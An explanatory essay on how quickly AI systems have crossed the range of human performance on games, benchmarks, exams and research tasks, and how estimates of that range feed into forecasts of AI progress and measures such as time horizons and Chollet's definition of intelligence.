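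Go is the best example of how a crossing can look sudden when the measurement starts late. Scott Alexander once cited it as evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because no program had beaten a professional in a fair game by September 2015, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one in March 2016. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) measures from beginner level instead and finds that the crossing took more than thirty years rather than six months.

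Other counts stop too early or start too late. Korzekwa (2020) ended the StarCraft count with a win over a player who apparently finished 13th in that year's championship circuit, which puts the program among the professionals but not above them all. The result also depends on how fast the program is allowed to give commands. Some tasks have no start date because developers tested their programs only against experts, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* points out.

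### Photographs and eye scans

Board games may be unusual, as AI Impacts acknowledges, so other tasks matter too. The fastest crossing in the table is for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An answer counts as correct if any of five guesses at what a picture shows is right. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. The better of two people who had studied the categories scored 94.9%. Programs passed the untrained median in 2012, with 84.7%, and the better trained person in 2015, with 95.5%.

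Programs took three years to pass through the human range on this task, a sixteenth of the time they took in chess, but the range was also much narrower. On the log-odds scale, the gap between 81% and 94.9% is about 1.5 units, while the gap between chess ratings of 800 and 2882, the highest a human has reached, is about 12. Programs therefore covered an eighth of the distance in a sixteenth of the time, which is only about twice as fast. The comparison is rough because a chess game involves dozens of decisions and classifying a photograph involves only one.

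The human range on ImageNet was probably narrow because hardly anyone practises the task. The trained person had learned many of the categories and practised on a few hundred photographs, whereas chess champions play for decades. If thousands of people had competed at ImageNet for prize money, the best might have stayed ahead of the programs for several more years.

In diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the back of the eye, programs took much longer to cross a smaller gap. Doctors look for the disease in images of the eye. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a doctor or program catches, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, puts the average specialist's sensitivity at 82% and specificity at 95%. The first program, in 1996, had a sensitivity of 88.4% and a specificity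 of 83.5%, so it already caught more disease than the average specialist but raised false alarms about three times as often.

In late 2016, a Google program matched eight specialists at detecting diabetic retinopathy, with 97.5% sensitivity and 93.4% specificity. Johnson describes the crossing as taking around ten years, though the start and end dates are twenty years apart. Either way, programs took at least three times as long to close the last small gap to the specialists as they took to get from the level of untrained people to that of trained people on ImageNet.

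### Months for some newer tests

Recent crossings have often been much faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) says that most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, "saturate within years or even months". A benchmark saturates when the best models get close to the top score and the test can no longer tell them apart.

A striking case is ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles run by the ARC Prize Foundation. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Human test-takers averaged 60%. The best AI score rose from 3.0% to 84.6% in the nine months between May 2025 and February 2026.

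On the log-odds scale, that is a gain of about 5.2 units, or 900 Elo points. Chess programs gained about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006, so a gain of that size would have taken them 21 years. AI passed the human average of 60% within those nine months, but that average doesn't show how widely the test-takers' scores varied, so it isn't enough to tell when AI passed the weakest person or whether it has passed the strongest.

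IQ tests show the spread among people. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a blog post from 2026, cites Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project, which tests AI models on questions kept offline so that the models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. The best scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026. A score of 90 is higher than about 25% of people's scores, and 125 is higher than about 95%, so the models crossed most of the human range on this test in a little over two years.

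Programming shows a similar pace. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* finds that OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 models were each about one standard deviation better than the one before, measured by the spread among people, on both Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and the AIME, an American high school mathematics competition. OpenAI released the three models within about seven months. Two standard deviations would take someone from the middle of the field to the top 2%.

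On other tasks, AI has not yet reached the top of the human range. The AI company Anthropic built a test of research judgement, called TASTE, that measures how often a model's scores for AI safety research proposals agree with human preferences. Anthropic's researchers agreed with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time, and its best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. If guessing gets 50%, Fable 5 is about a third of the way from guessing to the researchers' level on the log-odds scale. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, none met its standard for an employee.

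### Width divided by pace

A crossing time is effort divided by pace, and one common unit for the effort is effective compute, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better methods. If a new method gets the same result with a tenth of the computing power, effective compute has grown tenfold. If crossing the human range takes $W$ tenfold increases, and effective compute grows by $g$ tenfold increases a year, the crossing takes

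$$T = \frac{W}{g} \text{ years.}$$

Nobody knows $W$, but there are several estimates. Redwood Research thinks a tenfold increase in effective compute moves an AI up by a little over one human standard deviation, and uses 1.2. Part of the evidence comes from exams. OpenAI's GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, and it scored 0.5 standard deviations higher on the SAT, a test for university applicants, 1.2 higher on the law school admission test and 1.9 higher on a calculus exam.

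Brain size gives a much higher figure. According to Redwood Research, one standard deviation in brain volume is about 12%, and people with that much more volume score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. Twenty increases of 12% make a brain about ten times as large, so a tenfold increase corresponds to 20 × 0.3 = 6 standard deviations in IQ. Redwood Research gives this estimate less weight than the one from exams.

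*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* gives an estimate in between, equating a tenfold increase in effective compute with about 50 IQ points, with a plausible range of 25 to 100. On IQ tests built on a log-odds scale, a person's chance of answering a typical question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. On AI tests, the same rise takes roughly a tenfold increase in effective compute. A reader objected that test designers choose the difficulty of their questions so that the test isn't useless within weeks, so the speed at which models improve on it partly reflects that choice. If so, the estimate is a poor guide to how much effort a gain in IQ requires.

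The next table uses these figures to estimate how long AI would take to get from the second-lowest person in a thousand to the second-highest (an IQ of about 57 to 143). In one column, only hardware improves, and computing power doubles every two years. In the other, effective compute grows tenfold a year, roughly the rate the post gives for recent AI.

| Gain per tenfold increase | Width of the range, in tenfold increases | Doubling every two years | Tenfold every year |
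|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 standard deviations | 4.8 | 32 years | 4.8 years |
| 50 IQ points (3.3 standard deviations) | 1.7 | 11 years | 1.7 years |
| 6 standard deviations | 1.0 | 6 years | 1 year |

The widest range in the table takes 4.8 years to cross when effective compute grows quickly, and the narrowest takes 6 years when it grows slowly, so crossing times alone can make the wider range look narrower. Neither the decades that chess took nor the nine months on ARC-AGI-2 proves how wide the human range is.

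The table also assumes that every tenfold increase has the same effect, which may be wrong near the top of the human range. Redwood Research thinks AI has historically moved past the best humans more slowly than its figure of 1.2 implies, and that another measure may fit better there. On that measure, each tenfold increase improves an AI's place in a ranking of professionals by a factor of 20, for example from 2,000th best to 100th.

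### Programs that search and programs that learn

How quickly a system improves with extra computing power also depends on how it works. A Slate Star Codex reader explained that early chess programs mostly searched every possible sequence of moves up to some depth. A typical position has about thirty legal moves, so searching one move deeper takes about thirty times as much work. If computers get faster by a constant factor each year, search depth therefore grows by a constant number of moves, which may be why chess ratings rose so steadily.

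Strong human players look at far fewer moves because they know from experience which ones to ignore. AlphaGo learned to do something similar from examples and practice games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. Between the 15th and 40th hours of training, one version's rating rose from about 2400 to about 4000. Redwood Research estimates that this took it from around the level of the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat better than the best.

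Twenty-five hours and more than thirty years measure different things, because the hours cover only the running time of one finished design on powerful computers and leave out the decades people spent developing it. Redwood Research warns that timings within a single training run can mislead for other reasons. For example, the final AlphaGo Zero used a bigger model and seems to have needed more computing power to reach the same ratings.

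But the short training run does show that once people have a good way to learn a task, going from strong player to champion can take little extra computing power. This supports the narrow view of effort for that part of the range in one game.

AI Impacts anticipated part of this problem, noting that past crossing times are less informative about the future if AI improves by a substantially different method, such as systems improving themselves. It thought the size of the human range compared with the space below it would still be informative.

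### Forecasts that need a figure for the range

Forecasters predicting what happens after AI reaches human level often need to estimate the size of the human range. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, also by Scott Alexander, describes researcher Tom Davidson's model, which depends on the gap in effective compute between an AI that can do 20% of jobs and one that can do all of them.

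Brain sizes suggest that less than a tenfold increase in effective compute separates people of low and high ability. But GPT-4 used about 100 times as much effective compute as GPT-3, and the improvement seemed smaller than the step from AI that can do 20% of jobs to AI that can do all of them. From rough arguments like these, Davidson estimated that this step takes between one and nine tenfold increases, most likely around four. Redwood Research estimates that effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year. At that rate, one tenfold increase would take ten months, four would take 3.4 years and nine would take almost eight years. The times in Davidson's model would be shorter, because AI speeds up its own development along the way.

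The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses the human range of research skill to forecast how quickly AI will improve once it can do all the coding at an AI company. It assumes that research taste then limits progress, meaning skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. By default, it treats a researcher with better research taste than 99.9% of others as 3.7 times as good at this as the median researcher.

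The forecast also needs a figure for how quickly AI gains research taste as effective compute grows. The AI Futures Project estimated this from how fast AI has moved through the human range on a variety of measures, so crossing times directly affect the forecast.

A simplified version of the model shows why this matters. Suppose that each doubling of effective compute multiplies AI's research taste by $2^m$, but also makes further improvements $2^\beta$ times as hard to find. If nothing else changes, each doubling in the speed of research takes $b$ times as long as the one before, where

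$$b = 2^{\beta/m - 1}.$$

If $m$ is larger than $\beta$, $b$ is below 1 and each doubling comes faster than the last until progress approaches some limit. If $m$ is smaller, progress from taste alone slows down.

With the model's median figures, $b$ is 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. This means $m$ is about 79% of $\beta$, and AI would have to gain taste only about 26% faster for progress to stop slowing down. An earlier forecast by the AI Futures Project, for its scenario *AI 2027*, had each doubling taking about two thirds as long as the last. The group attributes most of the change to a lower estimate of how quickly AI gains taste. The new estimate is very uncertain, though, and in 38% of the model's simulations the doublings still get faster.

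The forecast also depends on the width of the human range, and a wider range makes it faster. The model measures AI's progress in human standard deviations, so $m$ depends on how many of them AI gains and how much taste each one adds. Because the model takes the speed of the crossing from past data, a wider range only makes each standard deviation add more taste. If the top researcher were 5.2 times as good as the median instead of 3.7, and AI moved through the range at the same speed, $b$ would fall to 1.

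The model's later milestones also depend on the human range. A "superintelligent AI researcher" is one whose lead over the company's best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one. If these leads multiply, and the best researcher is 3.7 times as good as the median, the AI would be 3.7³, or about 50 times, as good as the median. If the best researcher were ten times as good as the median, the AI would have to be a thousand times as good. Nobody has any data on whether ability continues this far on the same scale. Even within the human range, the evidence for this scale includes a survey with only twelve answers.

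Redwood Research makes a similar calculation using the distance from a company's median employee to its best few as the unit. In a hypothetical example, AI takes two years to cover that distance, then automates AI research and makes five years' worth of progress in one year. That would put it 2.5 such distances above the best employees. If the crossing had taken one year, AI would end up five above them. A faster crossing therefore leads to a forecast of AI further above people a year later. If the crossing was fast because AI was already helping with the research, the calculation would have to correct for that.

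Some forecasts don't depend on an estimate of the top of the human range. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, presents a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. It doesn't assume that AI ever gets better research taste than people. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032, and in most of its simulations AI research produces 300 to 3,000 times as much by 2035. METR concludes that extremely powerful AI could still arrive on this slower schedule. The human range matters most for the AI Futures model's fast timelines, which reach superintelligence by about the middle of 2031.

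### Would a wide range give people more warning?

If the human range is wide, people should see mediocre AI long before they see brilliant AI, and have time to respond. Alexander describes a project that takes five years to reach the level of a chimpanzee and then, with steady progress, fifty more to pass Einstein. He thought AI might cross the human range in common sense, scientific planning and politics as slowly as it had in chess.

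Chess also offers some evidence that machines don't suddenly speed up when they pass the best people. Programs gained about 43 rating points a year before they passed the best players, and about 47 a year between 2006 and 2020, when the top program rating rose from 2902 to 3558.

However, Alexander saw that a wide range could also be bad news. Evolution took humans beyond chimpanzees in a short time, so if the distance between them is enormous, intelligence must be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compared it to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. On this view, a wide range is a reason to expect AI to cross it quickly. He admitted that the comparison didn't match AI at the time, because building a better chess engine or self-driving car took a lot of work. Since then, developers have made much better language models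 partly by using more computing power, which fits the comparison better.

*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* predicts little warning for a related reason. It suggests that, for at least some kinds of mind, small changes in design or computing power near genius level can greatly increase intelligence. It argues that forecasts based on computing power miss this because they neglect the gap between Einstein and ordinary people. Differences between people are weak evidence for such large gains, since a genius may have fewer faults than other people, as in Grace's rocket car example.

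How long AI takes to cross the human range may depend as much on when it arrives there as on how wide the range is. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model, thinks a later start could mean a faster crossing, because companies will have built up vast amounts of computing power by then. In the model, however, earlier dates are associated with faster takeoffs.

AI progress could also slow down just as it leaves the human range. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* points out that models have so far learned mostly from what people have written, which makes it easier to catch up with people than to overtake them. To go further, developers need better data than people have produced, and creating it may become increasingly expensive. A slowdown would give people more time to react, but only after AI had reached the level of the best humans. It might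 not happen in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers and developers can generate new training data cheaply.

An AI's abilities are also uneven, so there may be no single crossing of the human range that could serve as a warning. Alexander noted that self-driving cars were already much better than people at judging distances and reacting quickly, and much worse at coping with ice or an animal running into the road. Their average performance therefore fell within the human range, although almost none of their skills did. A regulator who watched only the average would expect driving to improve slowly and visibly from poor to excellent, while a company that needed only quick reactions could already have had a machine better than any human.

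## Where do AI systems fall beside people on tests of skill?

The unevenness that Alexander noticed in self-driving cars also appears in exam results. OpenAI announced at GPT-4's launch in March 2023 that the model had scored in the top 10% on the Uniform Bar Exam, a test for new lawyers in much of the United States. But Martínez (2024) points out in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* that OpenAI also placed the model between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on a school exam in English literature, and at about the 54th on the writing part of the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school.

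A person with GPT-4's bar exam and English results would be unusual. If scores on two tests correlate at 0.6, someone at the 90th percentile on one typically reaches about the 78th on the other, so an employer can learn something about a graduate's general ability from a single exam. GPT-4's bar exam result, however, was a poor guide to its English results.

### What one score predicts

AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and the pattern is stronger than in people. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared 19 language models on five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. A single common factor, calculated much like *g*, explained 90% of the variance in their scores, compared with the usual 40% to 60% in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models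 on ten benchmarks, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study that found about 66%.

These correlations help to predict one model's scores from those of other models, but they don't show where the models stand beside people. Suppose three models take a vocabulary test and a test of visual puzzles, and get these percentiles on the human scale:

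| | Vocabulary | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84th | 2nd |
| Model B | 98th | 7th |
| Model C | 99.9th | 16th |

Measured in human standard deviations, the models' vocabulary and puzzle scores correlate perfectly, because each gain of one standard deviation in vocabulary comes with a gain of half a standard deviation in puzzles. Yet predicting Model C's puzzle score from its vocabulary score, using the human correlation of 0.6, would put it at about the 96th percentile, when it is at the 16th. Like *g*, the common factor would stay the same if all three models' puzzle scores fell by the same large amount.

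Krakauer also explains why the correlations are so high. Developers build each model to improve on the last, so his models aren't a random sample, and scores on all the tests rise together from the early models to the later ones. In the same way, height and vocabulary would correlate strongly in a school with pupils aged five to fifteen, although among children of the same age, the tall ones don't know many more words than the short ones. The correlations are also high because models learn from much of the same text and companies try to do well on well-known benchmarks.

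When Krakauer looked at shorter periods on four of the benchmarks, the common factor explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among the four models released from September 2024 onwards. Companies had started to train some models specifically for long chains of reasoning, which may have made their skills less even. But the later group is so small that the drop could be due to chance.

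A human test can also stop measuring what it was designed to measure when an AI system takes it. *Position* (2025), which opposes giving human tests to AI, examined a personality questionnaire. One underlying trait explains most of the variance in people's answers to the questions about open-mindedness, but it explained about 6% in a language model's answers. Personality isn't ability, so this doesn't show that IQ questions have the same problem, but it does show why they need to be checked.

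The best AI models now score around 125 on IQ tests. In a person, that score would suggest a good chance of doing well at university or in a demanding job, because researchers have measured how IQ scores correlate with those outcomes in people. For an AI, the score shows only how well it solves the kind of puzzle on the test.

### A line or a list

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that people and AI could not both be placed on a single line of intelligence. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and any way of weighting them is partly arbitrary. One researcher's formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another, equally reasonable formula gives a very different number.

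People find it natural to measure skill by what people do well. We can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and a scale that gave these skills heavy weight would put us near the bottom. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human minds "familiar intelligence" and AI "strange intelligence", which combines abilities far above ours with mistakes that few people would make.

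They think both critics and enthusiasts of AI draw bad conclusions from single tasks. An image program that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle has a blind spot, but people have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody concludes from these that people aren't intelligent. Nor does a high IQ score show that an AI has the other abilities that usually go with it in people.

One reply is that different tasks share many parts. Lawyers, programmers and accountants all have to understand instructions, keep track of intermediate results and notice mistakes. A system that gets better at these will get better at many jobs. A rough ordering could then predict a lot, even if nobody can justify the exact weights. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, similarly thinks that a higher benchmark score usually means a better model, but that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, so nobody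 can say how much better.

The reply works best when one system is at least as good as another at everything, because the order is then the same whatever the weights. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, contains an example. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took their categories from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a summary of a century of research on human test scores, and gave each of ten categories a maximum of 10 points:

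| Category | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in every category, so it scores higher under any positive weights. How far it falls short of the well-educated adult, who defines a score of 100, depends on the weights. GPT-5 would score 69% if the reading-and-writing and mathematics categories each counted three times as much as the others, and 46% if the two long-term memory categories did.

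The scale also has only one human reference point, so GPT-5's total score of 57% doesn't mean that it beat 57% of adults. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the figures are out of date for the best models.

Adding up the points can also hide a serious weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets excellent performance in one category make up for no ability in another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) doubts that a system that can't keep new information between sessions could count as generally intelligent, however well it did elsewhere.

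Suppose a project has ten steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A person succeeds at each step 90% of the time. An AI succeeds 99% of the time at the first nine steps and 10% at the last. Their average success rates are almost identical (90% and 90.1%), but the person finishes 35% of projects (0.9¹⁰) and the AI only 9% (0.99⁹ × 0.1). If someone else takes over the last step and always gets it right, the AI does far better than the person, finishing 91% of projects compared with 39%.

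When jobs share parts, a ranking is useful as long as the jobs don't also need something the AI can't do. Successive AI models are often easy to rank because they tend to have similar weak points, but comparing an AI with a person is much harder.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the theory behind Hendrycks and colleagues' categories from the decisions they made in applying it. Psychologists developed the theory to describe people, with no view about whether a machine would pass. But Hendrycks and colleagues had to choose how to adapt the tests to machines, how to weight them and what counts as passing, and others need to be able to inspect those choices.

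### Questions for specialists and puzzles for everyone

The same generation of AI models can score above nearly everyone or below an average person, depending on the tasks. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a benchmark of very hard academic questions, written by specialists because models were getting nearly perfect scores on older tests. *ReThinker* (2026) gives results for 2,158 of these questions, which cover more than 100 subjects. GPT-4 and Claude 3 got fewer than 10% right, and Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, got about 25%.

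*ReThinker* also gives an average of over 90% for human experts. At best, this describes experts who each answer questions in their own field, because nobody is expert enough in a hundred subjects to get that score on the whole exam. About 45% of the questions are on mathematics and 10% on biology and medicine. A mathematician who got 90% of the mathematics questions right and none of the others would score 41%, and a biologist who did the same in biology and medicine would score 9%. Even 41% is generous, since few mathematicians know every branch of their subject.

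Grok 4 was therefore far behind a team of experts, but probably ahead of almost any individual who wasn't a mathematician, since most people would score close to zero. On the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which need no specialist knowledge, the best AI in May 2025 was still far below the human average of 60%. For a while, then, the best models did better than most people on the expert questions but worse on the puzzles. AI has since passed the human average on the puzzles.

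Benchmarks also tend to leave out work that a computer can't mark. In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on AI's ability to help with AI research. The update included some tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

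Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever worked. This is easiest when a computer can check each attempt, as it can in mathematics and programming. Benchmarks are also easiest to build in these subjects, so tests tend to cover the work that AI has had the most training in.

Even within one company's research, AI is much better at some tasks than at others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's AI agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. The same agents would look like good research assistants if a test covered only monitoring, and poor ones if it covered only writing that code.

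### Whose scores are the baseline?

A human baseline is the group of people whose scores researchers compare with an AI's. Martínez's work on the bar exam shows how much the choice of this group matters. The exam has 400 points, half for multiple-choice questions and half for essays and other written tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298.

OpenAI didn't explain how it worked out that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The closest match Martínez found was in unofficial charts of February exams in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, for example, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-timers. The median score in the Illinois charts was about 264 for a February exam and 282 for a July one, so GPT-4 was about 34 points above the median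 February candidate but only 16 above the median July one.

Martínez then estimated its percentile for three other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who took the exam in July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(His summary puts the model at the 48th percentile for the whole exam among people who passed.) The model's score is the same in every row. It ranks lowest among people who passed, the only ones who can become lawyers, because that group leaves out the weakest candidates.

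The estimates are rough because Martínez had to assume that scores follow a bell curve. He got the same multiple-choice score when he repeated the test, but found problems with how the written answers were marked, so the essay score of 140 could be wrong. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam rejected his conclusion.

The comparison also depends on exam conditions. Candidates take the exam without books, while GPT-4 had learned from an enormous amount of text, probably including much of the relevant law. Martínez compares this to taking the exam with the books open. Candidates who could look things up would presumably do better, so for some purposes a fair baseline would be lawyers with a law library. METR partly addresses this problem in its own tests by generally giving people the same instructions and tools as the AI.

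### How often does the AI have to succeed?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which describes an AI's skill without a percentile. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The AI usually finishes several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours.

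METR records which tasks a model completes and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{s}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $s$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the odds are even.

On its original set of tasks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. At 80% success, its horizon was 27 minutes. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds of success by four and requires tasks almost eleven times shorter, which makes $s$ about 0.58. On the same curve, the horizon at 99% success would be about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the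 result.

The right figure depends on the job. A programmer who can check the AI's work in five minutes may be happy with a 50% success rate on tasks that would take her an afternoon. A hospital that can't check each result would want much more than 80%.

An AI with a 50% horizon of two hours can also succeed every time at some two-hour tasks and fail every time at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A different selection of two-hour tasks could have given a very different horizon.

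METR (2026) estimated the time horizons of 14 models again with a larger set of tasks and new software for running them. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half. Most of the changes were within the original margins of error, which were wide. For Opus 4.5, the original range was 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

Equal ratios between AI time horizons don't represent equal gains in skill. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

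The human times come from professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom went to one of the world's top 100 universities. METR takes the geometric mean of their times and includes only successful attempts. If three people finish a task in 30, 60 and 120 minutes and a fourth gives up, the task counts as one hour long. METR compares its professionals to new employees because they don't know the project. Someone who does may be up to ten times faster, according to Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Measured against that person's times, an AI's horizon would be up to ten times shorter.

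Horizons also depend on the subject. METR's tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving cars. Horizons grew at similar rates in many areas but from very different levels, and METR expects horizons to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands across all paid work.

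The best models have since reached the limit of these tests. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, in May 2026, it warned that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. According to Naam, the model's horizon at 80% success was about 4 hours.

Figures from real work are much lower. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Naam estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, and agents at Google on tasks of about 9 minutes. His OpenAI figure already allows for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools.

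Part of the gap arises because METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite test of success, while real requests depend on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project. But the figures from real work don't include a human success rate. A colleague given the same unclear requests would also fail at some of them, so the agents' 46% shouldn't be compared with 100%.

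## How well do AI systems learn compared with people?

Exam scores and time horizons measure what an AI can do after training, but not how much training it needed. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, thinks nobody can judge a system's intelligence without knowing this. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", which is close to what Drexler and Barnett mean by learning ability.

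### How to buy skill

Chollet measures this efficiency over a scope, the set of tasks of interest. For general AI, he thinks people should be the standard of comparison. Priors are whatever a system already has when it starts a task, such as a baby's sense that objects don't vanish, or rules a programmer wrote. Experience is what the system takes in while it learns. Generalization difficulty is how much the situations it must handle differ from those it has already encountered.

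Chollet's full formula also gives weights to different tasks. Without them, a system that reaches the required skill on a task gets a score of roughly

$$\frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

He measures all three quantities as amounts of information, so seeing the same example a second time adds no experience.

Noughts and crosses shows why skill alone is a poor guide to learning ability. Only 5,478 positions can arise, and a programmer could store the right move for each one. The program would never lose, but it would have learned nothing and would be useless on a board with four rows. Another program might fill in the same table by playing a million games. A child who works out after five games that she has to block her opponent's lines plays worse than either program, but she can play on the bigger board. The first program got its skill from priors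 and the second from experience. Both would score close to zero on Chollet's formula, because they only face positions they have stored.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition of intelligence, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. Drexler's example of an expert who can no longer form memories supports the doubt, because by Chollet's definition the expert would lose most of his intelligence as soon as he lost that ability. The definition describes learning ability better than it describes everything people mean by "intelligence".

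Test designers also have to deal with skill that comes from large amounts of training data. Chollet's first ARC puzzles, released in 2019, all differed from one another so that nobody could pass by memorising answers. But a developer can ask a model to write new puzzles of the same kind, have it solve them, check the solutions by computer and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of these, a new test puzzle is much like ones the model has already seen.

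*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, argues that something like this happened, intentionally or not. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, it sent the puzzles as grids of numbers, without naming the benchmark or explaining which colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, the model still treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does.

### Games without instructions

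The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test learning more directly. Each environment is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to work out what these actions do and what counts as winning. The official prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to reply. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

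The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the AI takes $a$, the AI's score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a small, capped bonus for beating the baseline. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. In practice, the foundation stops a run when the AI has used five times the human number. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

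AI systems that play quite differently can therefore get the same score. An AI that finished every level with 1.8 times as many actions as the baseline would score about 30%. So would one that matched the baseline on levels worth 30% of the points and failed the rest.

Ten members of the public tried each environment, and it qualified for the test if at least two of them finished it on their first attempt. The foundation's statement that humans solve 100% of the environments therefore doesn't mean that every person does, though many environments had six or more successes. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle figures if their number is even. If only two people finish a level, the baseline is the higher of their two action counts, and the person who set it still did better than the eight who failed. Some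 successful players need more actions than the baseline, and someone who needs 1.5 times as many would score 44%.

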